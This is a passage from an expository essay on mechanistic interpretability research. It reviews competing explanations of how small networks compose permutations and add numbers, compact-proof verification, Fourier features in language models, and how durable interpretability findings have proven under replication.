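Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the experiment and trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. They noticed that one neuron's input, before the ReLU, took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset of the same subgroup. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6 for the best match to each neuron. For over 99% of the neurons, grouping the rearrangements by coset reduced the variation in the neuron's input, usually to almost nothing.

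One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether ab moves the card in place 5 to place 1. It adds a number that depends on b to a number that depends on a:

| Place k | If b moves the card from place 5 to place k | If a moves the card from place k to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

Suppose b moves the card to place 2, which contributes −2. If a then moves the card in place 2 to place 1, it contributes 2 and the total is zero. The total is zero only when a moves that same card to place 1. Any other total means that ab doesn't move the card from place 5 to place 1, so the neuron can lower the logits of every answer that does.

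ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Checking all 25 combinations of starting place and final place rules out every answer except the right one, without the network having to multiply two matrices.

Stander and colleagues also tested the 128 S5 networks by removing all the neurons that failed to match a coset. Accuracy didn't change in 126 networks, and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

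### Why the earlier evidence fitted both algorithms

Stander and colleagues reviewed the four lines of evidence and argued that a network using cosets would also produce most of it. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where it just means multiplying 1s and −1s.

The table above shows why the embeddings looked like matrices. We can write a rearrangement of five cards as a 5 × 5 matrix with a 1 where each card's old place meets its new place and zeros elsewhere. A number that depends only on where one card goes is a weighted sum of the entries in one column. This representation splits into a constant part and the 4 × 4 standard representation. The numbers in the table average zero, so they have no constant part and lie entirely in the directions that belong to the standard representation. A researcher who measures how much of the embedding lies in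 those directions will get 100%, even if the network only tracks where cards go.

The logits are just as ambiguous. A network that uses cosets this way in effect counts how many cards ab and c put in the same place, and that count is always one more than the trace in the standard representation. In S3, the counts are 3 for the right answer, 1 for an answer that is off by a swap and 0 for one that moves all three cards, while the traces are 2, 0 and −1. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the network's output, so even a perfect fit to the traces couldn't show which algorithm produced the logits. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

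Ablations don't help either, because removing the standard directions destroys both the matrices and the information about cosets. The tiny error in the recovered matrices is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the team first projected the activations onto the directions spanned by the entries of the product matrix. Whatever remained had to be a mixture of those entries.

Some of the new evidence separates the two accounts. Matrix multiplication doesn't explain why a neuron's input would take the same value across a whole coset. The output weights of neurons that matched the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons that matched different cosets of closely related subgroups, the average correlation was about zero, although these neurons often used the same representation. The network seems to organize its neurons by coset as well as by representation.

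### What both teams missed

Stander and colleagues wrote that they too had "completely" reverse engineered the networks, and they ran several experiments to confirm it. Swapping the embeddings of a and b reduced accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one embedding reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both had no effect, because the two numbers still cancelled. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value made the loss several million times smaller. They called this a very strange property that wouldn't be expected if the networks were multiplying matrices.

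In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so these networks couldn't be using exact cosets. But every experiment changed their performance in the same direction as before. For example, swapping the embeddings reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 3.9%, and the absolute value reduced the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045.

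The absolute value helps because these networks, like those of He and colleagues, rely on the part of ReLU that is the same for x and −x. That part is |x|/2, so replacing ReLU with |x| roughly doubles the useful signal.

The experiments can't show that a network uses exact cosets, which Stander and colleagues needed them to show. This holds even if the networks in the control experiment were doing something related. McCracken and colleagues found approximate cosets in networks that add modulo a prime, and proposed them as common ground between modular addition and permutation groups. If they are right, the similar results are less surprising.

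Wu and colleagues then found a pattern that connects the two earlier accounts. The six matrices of S3 rotate and reflect a triangle, so they move its corners onto one another. Other representations also have sets of points that their matrices rearrange in this way. The team found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights of a network trained on S4. For the standard representation of S5, the set is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

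Each neuron compares two corners. It calculates how far each corner lies along a fixed direction after a and b have moved them, then subtracts one distance from the other. If both land on the same corner, the difference is zero. The numbers from 4 to −4 in the example above are the positions of the five corners along such a direction. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of corners, and all the neurons use the same direction.

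So both teams had described something real. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that used a single representation and whose inputs were constant on cosets. A neuron with both properties must be tracking a corner in this way. But neither property explains how the neurons work together. Many choices of numbers are constant on cosets and give zero in the right cases, but most wouldn't solve the task well. Stander and colleagues also left out the output bias, a constant that the network adds to each logit, and this bias turned out to be large.

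The new account also explains why networks learned the standard representation of S5 much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had noticed in the first paper but couldn't explain. The smallest set of corners for the standard representation has five points, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other representation's smallest set has ten points, so its circuit needs 100. Across all the representations of S5, the smaller this set is, the more often networks learn the representation. This is good evidence for the corners, because the frequencies came from another team's experiments.

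### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

After two accounts had each fitted most of the evidence, Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test of their own account. They used compact proofs, a method that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a few months earlier.

The method uses a program called a verifier, which takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. This guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, although it may then be too low to be useful.

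The simplest verifier ignores the explanation and runs the network on every input. This brute-force approach gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for most networks. At the other extreme, a verifier can do no work and guarantee an accuracy of at least 0%, which researchers call a "vacuous" guarantee. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee an accuracy close to the true one in much less time than brute force takes.

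An explanation saves time by showing which cases the verifier can skip. The verifier has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a compact proof in effect gives the unexplained parts the most harmful values they could take, whereas an ordinary ablation uses zeros or averages. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, because a vague explanation gives a poor guarantee and a complicated one takes a long time to check.

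Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head, which gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down and copies whatever it attends to. A number's position in the list hardly matters.

There are nearly 17 million possible lists. But the team proved that, for transformers of this kind, it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers. If the network gets all the relevant simple lists right, it must get the complicated ones right too. Using more of the explanation saved more time but weakened the guarantee:

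| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation is slightly wrong about the network, and proofs that need less computation depend on it more. Better knowledge of the network recovers some of the loss. The last method also uses the fact that some quantities hardly vary with one of the numbers, and without this fact the guarantee fell to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation. Guarantees were also better for networks whose attention followed the proposed pattern more closely.

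Compact proofs are hard to use on larger networks mainly because worst-case errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, and so was their combined effect in practice. But they couldn't prove that the errors wouldn't reinforce one another, so the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. A poor guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation of the network is wrong, or only that nobody has found a good way to use it in a proof.

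### How much of S5 did the explanation cover?

Wu and colleagues built their verifier for S5 in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to construct an ideal network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the ideal network prefers the right answer.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate the most that the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

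The second step takes very little compute. Because all the neurons in a circuit use the same direction, the ideal network's logit for c depends only on how c differs from ab. The margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, so the verifier needs to run the ideal network only once.

The team trained 100 networks. Their verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The threefold speed-up is modest, but it should increase for larger groups because, for a fixed number of neurons, brute-force time grows with the cube of the group's size, while the verifier's time grows only with the square.

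The guarantee was 0% for about half of the networks. The team inspected these and found that many didn't fit the explanation. In some, different neurons used different directions, and in others, some pairs of corners were missing. After these networks were excluded, the remaining 55% of the total had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The verifier had therefore exposed a gap that the earlier kinds of evidence had missed, since the excluded networks all used representations and cosets as the two earlier papers described.

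The team also built a verifier based on cosets alone, and it guaranteed 0% for every network. The matrix-multiplication account, which treats the neurons' calculation as a black box, gave no useful guarantee either. These failures show that the earlier explanations were incomplete, or at least too vague to support a proof, but they are weak evidence that either one was wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a verifier involves choices, and that a better coset verifier might guarantee more.

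The part of the original claim about representations has continued to hold up. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that, in an idealized network that trains on every pair, each neuron almost always settles on one irreducible representation, whatever the group. The proof also explains why a neuron settles on only one when a function that is constant on cosets can mix several, which Stander and colleagues couldn't explain. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, still describes the networks as using some of a group's irreducible representations, and notes that researchers learn which ones only after training.

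The claim about multiplying matrices has not held up for S5 and S6. The matrix of ab is present in the neurons' combined activations, but the original claim was about how the neurons produce that matrix, so its presence is not enough to defend the claim.

### Can several explanations be right?

In this case, more evidence eventually separated the competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether more evidence can always do this. They call an explanation of a network "identifiable" if it is the only one that meets the researchers' criteria. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one value for each of its parameters.

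They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every possible circuit, and 85 of them gave the right output when the rest of the network was removed. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to describe its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 descriptions per circuit on average, or over 45,000 in total.

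The researchers also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that could be carrying them out. They tested each candidate with activation patching, checking whether the output changed as it would if the network were running the algorithm there. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Passing the causal test perfectly therefore did not show which algorithm the network used, or where.

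Larger networks made the problem worse. Increasing the number of neurons per layer from two to five raised the median number of circuit descriptions from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

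These numbers probably overstate the difficulty for the results discussed here. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of random noise the researchers added, so an explanation can easily fit all of them, whereas an explanation for S5 has to fit 14,400 pairs. Many of the circuits also overlap heavily, and the criteria didn't require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it left out. Méloux and colleagues suggest adding such a requirement and testing explanations in several ways. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation.

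They also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, several explanations of a network may be equally good if the goal is only to predict or control it. But Chughtai and colleagues claimed that their networks multiply matrices, and a claim about how a network computes its output needs evidence against the alternatives.

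### What completeness is worth

If Chughtai and colleagues fully reverse engineered their networks, the first proposed explanation of why findings last can't be a strict rule. If full reverse engineering requires deriving the multiplication from the weights, they didn't do it, but neither had Nanda and colleagues when the modular-addition result became famous. By that standard, full reverse engineering can't be what made the modular-addition result last.

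In both cases, the step that nobody had derived later changed, while the steps before and after it held up. This suggests that completeness matters for a claim about how a mechanism works, because a single unexplained step leaves room for a different algorithm. It matters much less for a claim that something exists. For example, the claim that induction heads exist has held up even though the simple account of how they work is incomplete.

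Even a complete explanation needs evidence that would have come out differently if a rival explanation were true. Chughtai and colleagues had no rival in mind, and nearly all their measurements would have looked the same in a network that used cosets. Stander and colleagues did consider a rival, but their causal experiments gave similar results in networks that couldn't use exact cosets. Both teams could have reduced the risk of mistaking one algorithm for another by running their tests on a network they knew worked differently. The hand-written circuit for the curve detectors came closer to a complete account because it specified every weight, but it didn't test that account against a rival algorithm.

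Compact proofs help with the other requirement, that the explanation leaves out no important component, because any omission lowers the guarantee. Yip and colleagues' loose error bound for modular addition exposed a gap in much the same way. A paper's own description of its completeness is a much poorer guide. Nanda and colleagues used the word "fully", and the first two papers on permutation groups used "completely", but all three left an important step for others to explain. Wu and colleagues claimed to understand only about half of their networks and could prove it for most of those.

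## Did these results survive because their settings were simple?

"Simple" can describe the network, the task or the claim. A small network makes a claim easier to confirm because researchers can examine every weight and train many copies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, for example, trained more than 1,400 networks to compare two kinds of attention. A task with known mathematical structure, such as modular addition, also helps because researchers know the right answer to every input and can use the mathematics as a guide to what to look for inside the network. A narrow claim is easier to confirm because fewer results would contradict it. The claim that a model contains induction heads can be true even if those heads explain very little of its behaviour.

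| Result | Small network | Task with known mathematics | Narrow claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier features | Yes, often a single layer | Yes | Yes |
| Curve detectors | No, a full image classifier | Only for artificial drawings of curves | Yes |
| Induction heads | No, models with up to 13 billion parameters | Only for repeated random tokens | Yes |

Findings can therefore hold up in networks that aren't small. Studying a small network on a task with known mathematics also doesn't guarantee a correct finding, since the claim that networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices came from such a setting and still failed.

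All three durable results are narrow claims, but that is partly because we picked them in hindsight and left out broader claims from the same papers that later shrank. We can test whether the modular-addition result held up because its setting was simple by looking for the same result in other settings.

### Ordinary addition in a language model

Placing numbers on circles could help a language model do ordinary addition because the last digit wraps round, even though the total doesn't. For example, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always gives a number ending in 5.

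Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, with prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They then calculated how much each layer contributed to the logit of every possible answer, and split these contributions into waves.

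The strongest fast waves repeated about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers. For 15 + 93, one MLP layer raised the logits of all even numbers, while slow waves raised those of all numbers near 108. The sum of the five largest waves peaked at exactly 108.

To test whether the model needed these waves, the team removed either the slow or the fast ones from the layers' outputs. The table shows the accuracy that remained:

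| Waves removed | From MLP layers | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model's answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, the answers were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly work out its last digit. The division isn't strict, because removing fast waves from both kinds of layer did much more damage than removing them from attention alone.

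The same model, trained from random weights on sums alone, reached 94.44% accuracy and showed no Fourier features. GPT-2 small, a smaller model, reached only 53.95% with this training, but got every test sum right when the team gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, however, learned Fourier features without any pretraining.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) suggests an explanation. When an answer takes up several tokens, a network has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations form. When the whole answer is a single token, as in the experiments with GPT-2-XL, several strategies work, and the representation that forms depends on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. So Fourier features seem to form reliably when part of the task requires modular arithmetic, and less reliably otherwise.

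The team also looked at the mistakes of models whose activations it couldn't inspect. Every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from Google's PaLM-2. This is weak evidence for Fourier features, because a person who forgets to carry a one is also off by 10.

### Do language models use the Clock?

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters, without training them further. The models correctly answered between 77.2% and 98.0% of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

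The researchers proposed that these models represent numbers on a "generalized helix", which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here h(a) is the model's activation for the number a, and C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The numbers 7, 37 and 97 are at the same point on the circle that repeats every ten numbers, but they have different positions on the line and on the largest circle.

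They tested the helix with activation patching. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activation for that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the right answer by as much as 7.21. Patching in the model's own activation for the right number raised it by 8.34, a standard statistical summary with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work, so the formula can't fit just any data.

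This is strong evidence that the models use periodic representations to add. But the helix doesn't fully describe how they represent numbers, since the statistical summary did better on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also claimed that the models add with the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and later layers convert that into logits. Patching in a fitted helix for a + b at the last token worked well, and they considered this compelling evidence for the Clock.

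Finding the answer on a helix is much weaker evidence for the Clock algorithm than for the helical representation. If a model represents all numbers on a helix, the answer will probably be on the helix too, however the model calculated it. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't isolate the trigonometric step, and compared this to the same gap in the work of Nanda and colleagues. Later studies of that gap found something closer to the Pizza algorithm in most of the small transformers they tested, so the Clock is an uncertain basis for explaining how other models calculate.

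### Or many small rules?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already given a different account, arguing that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. The paper covered two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

In the smaller Llama model, researchers selected the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers for each of the four basic operations, and recorded which problems activated them. For subtraction, one neuron is active when the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those answers. Other neurons respond when, for example, a number is even or falls in a certain range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the model's answer.

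An automatic procedure matched 91% of the selected neurons to at least one type of rule. The researchers had drawn up the list of types by looking at neurons, so this percentage partly reflects how broad the list is. The ablations are better evidence because they could easily have contradicted the account. For each problem, the researchers worked out which rules should apply and removed neurons that followed them. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

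This account was less successful at explaining the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues thought the model might fail when too few rules applied, but the problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer's logit on the problems it got wrong, which the team considered the more likely cause.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model already in public use. They replaced its MLP layers with a trained substitute made of features much like those of a sparse autoencoder, and followed how the features influenced one another. For 36 + 59, some features estimated that the answer was near 92. Others combined a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get an answer ending in 5, and together the two groups gave 95.

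When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, so it still estimated the size of the sum but got the last digit wrong. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, which is harder to explain. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model had to predict the year a journal was published from its volume number.

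### What the accounts agree on

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work on arithmetic in language models into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. The two camps overlap, since work from both supports the claim that language models represent numbers periodically. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a pattern that repeats every two numbers, and a feature for answers ending in 5 repeats every ten. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work by Štefánik and colleagues that found similar sinusoidal representations across model families.

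Researchers disagree about whether a model combines the two numbers by rotating positions on each circle, as in the Clock algorithm, or by adding up the effects of many separate rules.

The existing experiments don't rule out either account. The formulas that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to individual neurons kept about 75% of the real neurons' performance, so periodic patterns describe those neurons fairly well. But the neurons could follow these patterns without rotating anything. Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, which shows that its components are nearly sufficient but not how they work together. The heuristic account currently has slightly better support, because its ablations tested specific predictions about which neurons matter for which problems, whereas nobody has isolated the rotation that the Clock needs.

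*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tests language models on questions that require modular addition, such as which month is six months after August (8 plus 6, modulo 12). It reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers them with its ordinary base-10 addition, using waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, and the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. The experiments on small transformers suggest that a model would instead do the addition on a circle of 12 months.

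Patching activations between plain sums and questions about months changed the answers in predictable ways, which is good evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism. The model apparently adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts that to February. So studying the small networks helped predict that a much larger model would represent numbers with waves, but not which waves it would use or how it would solve a modular problem.

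### Modular addition in pictures

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed the kind of network. They used a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. They gave the model pictures of two handwritten letters, with A to W standing for the numbers 0 to 22, and trained it to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. A separate image classifier identified the letters it drew. The team put a + b and b + a together in either the training data or the test data, so the model couldn't answer a test question by recognizing a training question in reverse.

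With one picture per letter, the model first memorized the training pairs and later generalized, as the small transformers did. It used frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. The inputs to its MLP neurons contained products of waves in the proportions that the trigonometric identities require. For the cosine at frequency 1, the team measured 138,910 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 139,849 sin(wa)sin(wb). The expected products explained 87% to 96% of the variance for each cosine and sine at the four frequencies.

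Because these products were already present in the neurons' inputs, the attention layer had apparently done the multiplying. Experiments on ordinary transformers had mostly failed to find this step, so the diffusion model may be closer to the Clock than those transformers are. But Kim and colleagues chose which directions to measure by running the model with the correct answer already in place, which could make the fit look cleaner than the computation as a whole.

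A fixed picture is hardly different from a token, so the team also tried 256 pictures of each letter. The original design then failed to generalize, and making it wider didn't help. Adding an MLP layer before the attention layer did. The MLP layer grouped the varied pictures by letter, and the new model got 94% of unseen pairs right.

To find out when the model did its arithmetic, researchers replaced its unfinished picture with a noisy picture of a wrong letter. The model could correct the letter if the replacement came early, but never if it came at step 20 of 50 or later. The model's activity was concentrated in a few frequencies at the start and spread over many as the picture took shape. The point at which this concentration fell fastest predicted well when the model would stop correcting mistakes (R² = 0.84), across several moduli and two sets of handwritten characters.

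The detailed evidence for trigonometric products comes only from the version with one picture per letter. The periodic representation appeared in both versions, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on tokens or on a network that outputs logits. The diffusion model was small, so the experiment provides little evidence about size. Results from the language models suggest that size matters less than whether part of the task wraps around.

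### Five ways to generalize

Whether the modular-addition finding "generalizes" to language models depends on what has to match. Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another:

- **Functional:** its components do the same job.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Developmental:** they form at a similar point in training.
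- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they have a similar geometry in the weights or activations.

Trott considers a functional match the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The other kinds of match can make us more confident that the circuits are the same.

By these standards, the circles in language models are a configurational match for those in small networks, although their periods differ. The algorithmic and heuristic camps disagree about how other components use the circles, which is a question about the relational match.

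Trott applies the scheme to induction heads and argues that they match across models in function, development, relations and relative position. The relational match is less certain than the others. Trott treats it as part of the definition, because an induction circuit contains a previous-token head, but heads that pass the usual test on repeated text may use a different mechanism.

Trott then tested the developmental and positional matches for previous-token heads. The experiment used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each. At 16 points in training, every model read sentences from ten stories, and Trott measured how much attention each head paid to the preceding token. The score for a head is the average over a sentence of n tokens:

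R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i → i − 1), with i running from 2 to n

Here A(i → i − 1) is the share of attention that token i pays to the token before it.

Strong previous-token heads formed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in models of all four sizes. They formed slightly earlier and reached higher scores in larger models. Their positions were less consistent, and in the smallest model the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

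The scores of models with different seeds but the same size rose almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.99. Across sizes, the average was 0.95. Any two curves that start low, rise and level off will be strongly correlated, so the narrow window in which the heads appeared is more convincing than these correlations. The models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, which makes this an easy test of generality. Trott chose it because if any mechanism generalizes, it ought to do so here.

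Trott also suggests that induction heads might be so widespread because they work directly with tokens and because finding an earlier match is an obvious way to predict the next token, which is what language models are trained to do. This is another kind of simplicity, since the component's job can be simple even when the network is very large. Curve detectors may be similar, since they build on edges and help to recognize objects.

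### What are toy results good for?

Nikankin and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether algorithms found in small, specialized networks extend to general-purpose language models. A sceptic could argue that results from toy models hold up because they imply so little about deployed models that nothing we learn about deployed models could refute them.

This objection is largely right about the algorithm. If Llama adds months in base 10, that doesn't count against what Nanda and colleagues wrote about their own network. But the objection is weaker for the representation, because the toy results gave researchers a reason to look for periodic features in language models, and that search could have failed.

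Researchers often reply that toy networks are useful because new methods can be tested on them against a known answer. Lin (2025) used modular addition this way in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*. Lin's method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's output on each input, then finds the main patterns in these effects across inputs, each of which is a candidate feature.

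Lin first tried the method on a network without attention that added modulo 29. One group of patterns scored 26.53 out of 28 for matching the expected waves in a + b, compared with 1.80 for random patterns. In a small transformer that used only frequencies 1 and 12, the leading patterns in three sets of weights scored 3.86 to 3.90 out of 4 for matching waves at those frequencies. Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model, and it found grammatical features such as parts of speech better than a standard method did. Because the right features are known for modular addition, Lin could check the method there before using it on a language model, where nobody has a complete list of features.

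*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses the same task to study how learning transfers between languages. Its "languages" are two sets of tokens that represent the same numbers and share one small transformer. The paper argues that such analyses would be impossible with real languages and large models.

But it also describes the Clock as the algorithm the standard network uses, and that is now in doubt. A toy network is a good test of a method only if we know the right answer for that network. A method that looks for key frequencies, as Lin's does, can be checked against a finding that has held up well. But if a method is used to find how a network combines two numbers, and the result conflicts with the Clock, the result may be right and the Clock wrong.

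The same problem arises in larger networks. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tests the kind of tool Anthropic used on Claude against a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small. The circuit helps the model output a number larger than a given one. Because the earlier account of the circuit is itself an interpretation, a mismatch could mean that either the account or the tool's result is wrong. Transformers compiled from known programs avoid this problem, but their weights weren't learned by training, so a method that works on them may still fail on trained networks.

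## Does independent replication separate the durable results?

Successful replication alone doesn't reliably separate the findings that lasted from the claims that shrank. Many teams have found Fourier features and induction heads in their own networks, but researchers have also repeated much of the work behind the claims that shrank, often with the same results. The conclusions a successful replication supports depend on which parts of the original work the second team repeated.

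### Four kinds of repetition

The simplest kind of replication is to rerun the original code on the original data. If the numbers match, the researchers reported them correctly and published everything needed to produce them. But a rerun also repeats any flaw in the experiment's design.

Reruns can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public collection of training runs, describes two runs of addition modulo 113 with identical settings, data and random seed. One network ended up with four main frequencies, and the other had the same four plus a fifth. A GPU doesn't always add numbers in the same order, and 575-lab attributes the difference between the networks to the tiny rounding differences this causes, which 40,000 training steps can amplify. The two runs support the claim that networks use a few frequencies, but not a claim about exactly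 which frequencies a given seed produces.

Researchers can also check whether a finding was an accident of one training run by repeating the study on newly trained networks or on models the original team did not examine. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) retrained the original modular-addition network from six seeds, and the strongest frequencies again differed between seeds. Sager and colleagues report that networks trained in the same way from different seeds all used Fourier features, but their logits had a correlation of only 0.446.

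A team can replicate a finding by a different method, which guards against faults in the original one. Some papers have used mathematics to do this for Fourier features. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) proves that, with enough neurons, each neuron in an idealized network uses a single frequency. In the paper's experimental check, the weights of a 2,944-neuron network trained to add four numbers modulo 47 formed cosines. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts Fourier features from a general theory of how two-layer networks learn. *Assign and Add* (2026) compared a trained neuron with a formula that another researcher had derived on paper, and they matched almost perfectly, though the comparison covered only one neuron.

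Finally, a team can try to refute the claim with a test that should give one result if the claim is true and another if a rival explanation is true. Passing such tests is part of the definition of a durable claim, so it can't also explain why some claims are durable. The useful question is whether the other three kinds of repetition separate durable claims from those that shrank.

### Who repeated what

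The table sorts the main repetitions of each result. Some studies belong in more than one column, and "none known" doesn't mean nobody has tried.

| Claim | Same code or same network | New or different networks | Another method | Test designed to refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Durable** | | | | |
| Fourier features | 575-lab | Zhong and colleagues; *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* | *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*; *Alternating Gradient Flows* | Swaroop; Sager and colleagues |
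| Curve detectors | Gorton, in InceptionV1 | The earlier study of AlexNet | Gorton, with sparse autoencoders | The original team's rotated photographs and drawn curves |
| Induction heads | Elhage and colleagues, correcting their own diagram | Yin and Steinhardt; *Reading Without a Reader* | Elhage and colleagues, from the weights | Random tokens, in each new family of models |
| **Contracted** | | | | |
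| Networks add angles (the Clock) | None known | Zhong and colleagues, with ordinary attention | Kantamneni and Tegmark, in language models | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Networks multiply matrices | None known | Stander and colleagues | None known | Wu and colleagues |
| Induction heads explain most in-context learning | None known | Kapl and colleagues | *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Yin and Steinhardt; Şahin and colleagues |
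| The 26-head circuit | Miller and colleagues | Tigges and colleagues | Sparse autoencoder circuits | Nainani and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Causal tracing finds stored facts | *Does Localization Inform Editing?* | None known | None known | *Does Localization Inform Editing?* |
| Autoencoder features are true units | None known | *Polymorphism Is Rotation* | None known | Leask and colleagues; Heap and colleagues |

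Several of these repetitions are less independent than they look. Lawrence Chan co-wrote both the original modular-addition paper and the later study by Yip and colleagues of the model's MLP layer. Max Tegmark co-wrote the Pizza paper and the later paper claiming that language models use the Clock. Neel Nanda co-wrote the modular-addition paper, the study of permutation groups and the papers that introduced induction heads.

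Studies that share authors may also share assumptions, but shared authorship hasn't stopped researchers from reporting unwelcome results. Bilal Chughtai was first author on the paper that made the claim about multiplying matrices, and also helped show how much the 26-head circuit's score depends on the method. Stander and colleagues disputed a study that none of them had co-written, but they thanked Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of causing offence.

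In the table, replication doesn't cleanly separate the durable results from the claims that shrank. Most of the claims that shrank have been successfully replicated in some form, and several have been replicated more often than the curve detector finding. Only one other team has replicated that finding since 2020, and it used the same network.

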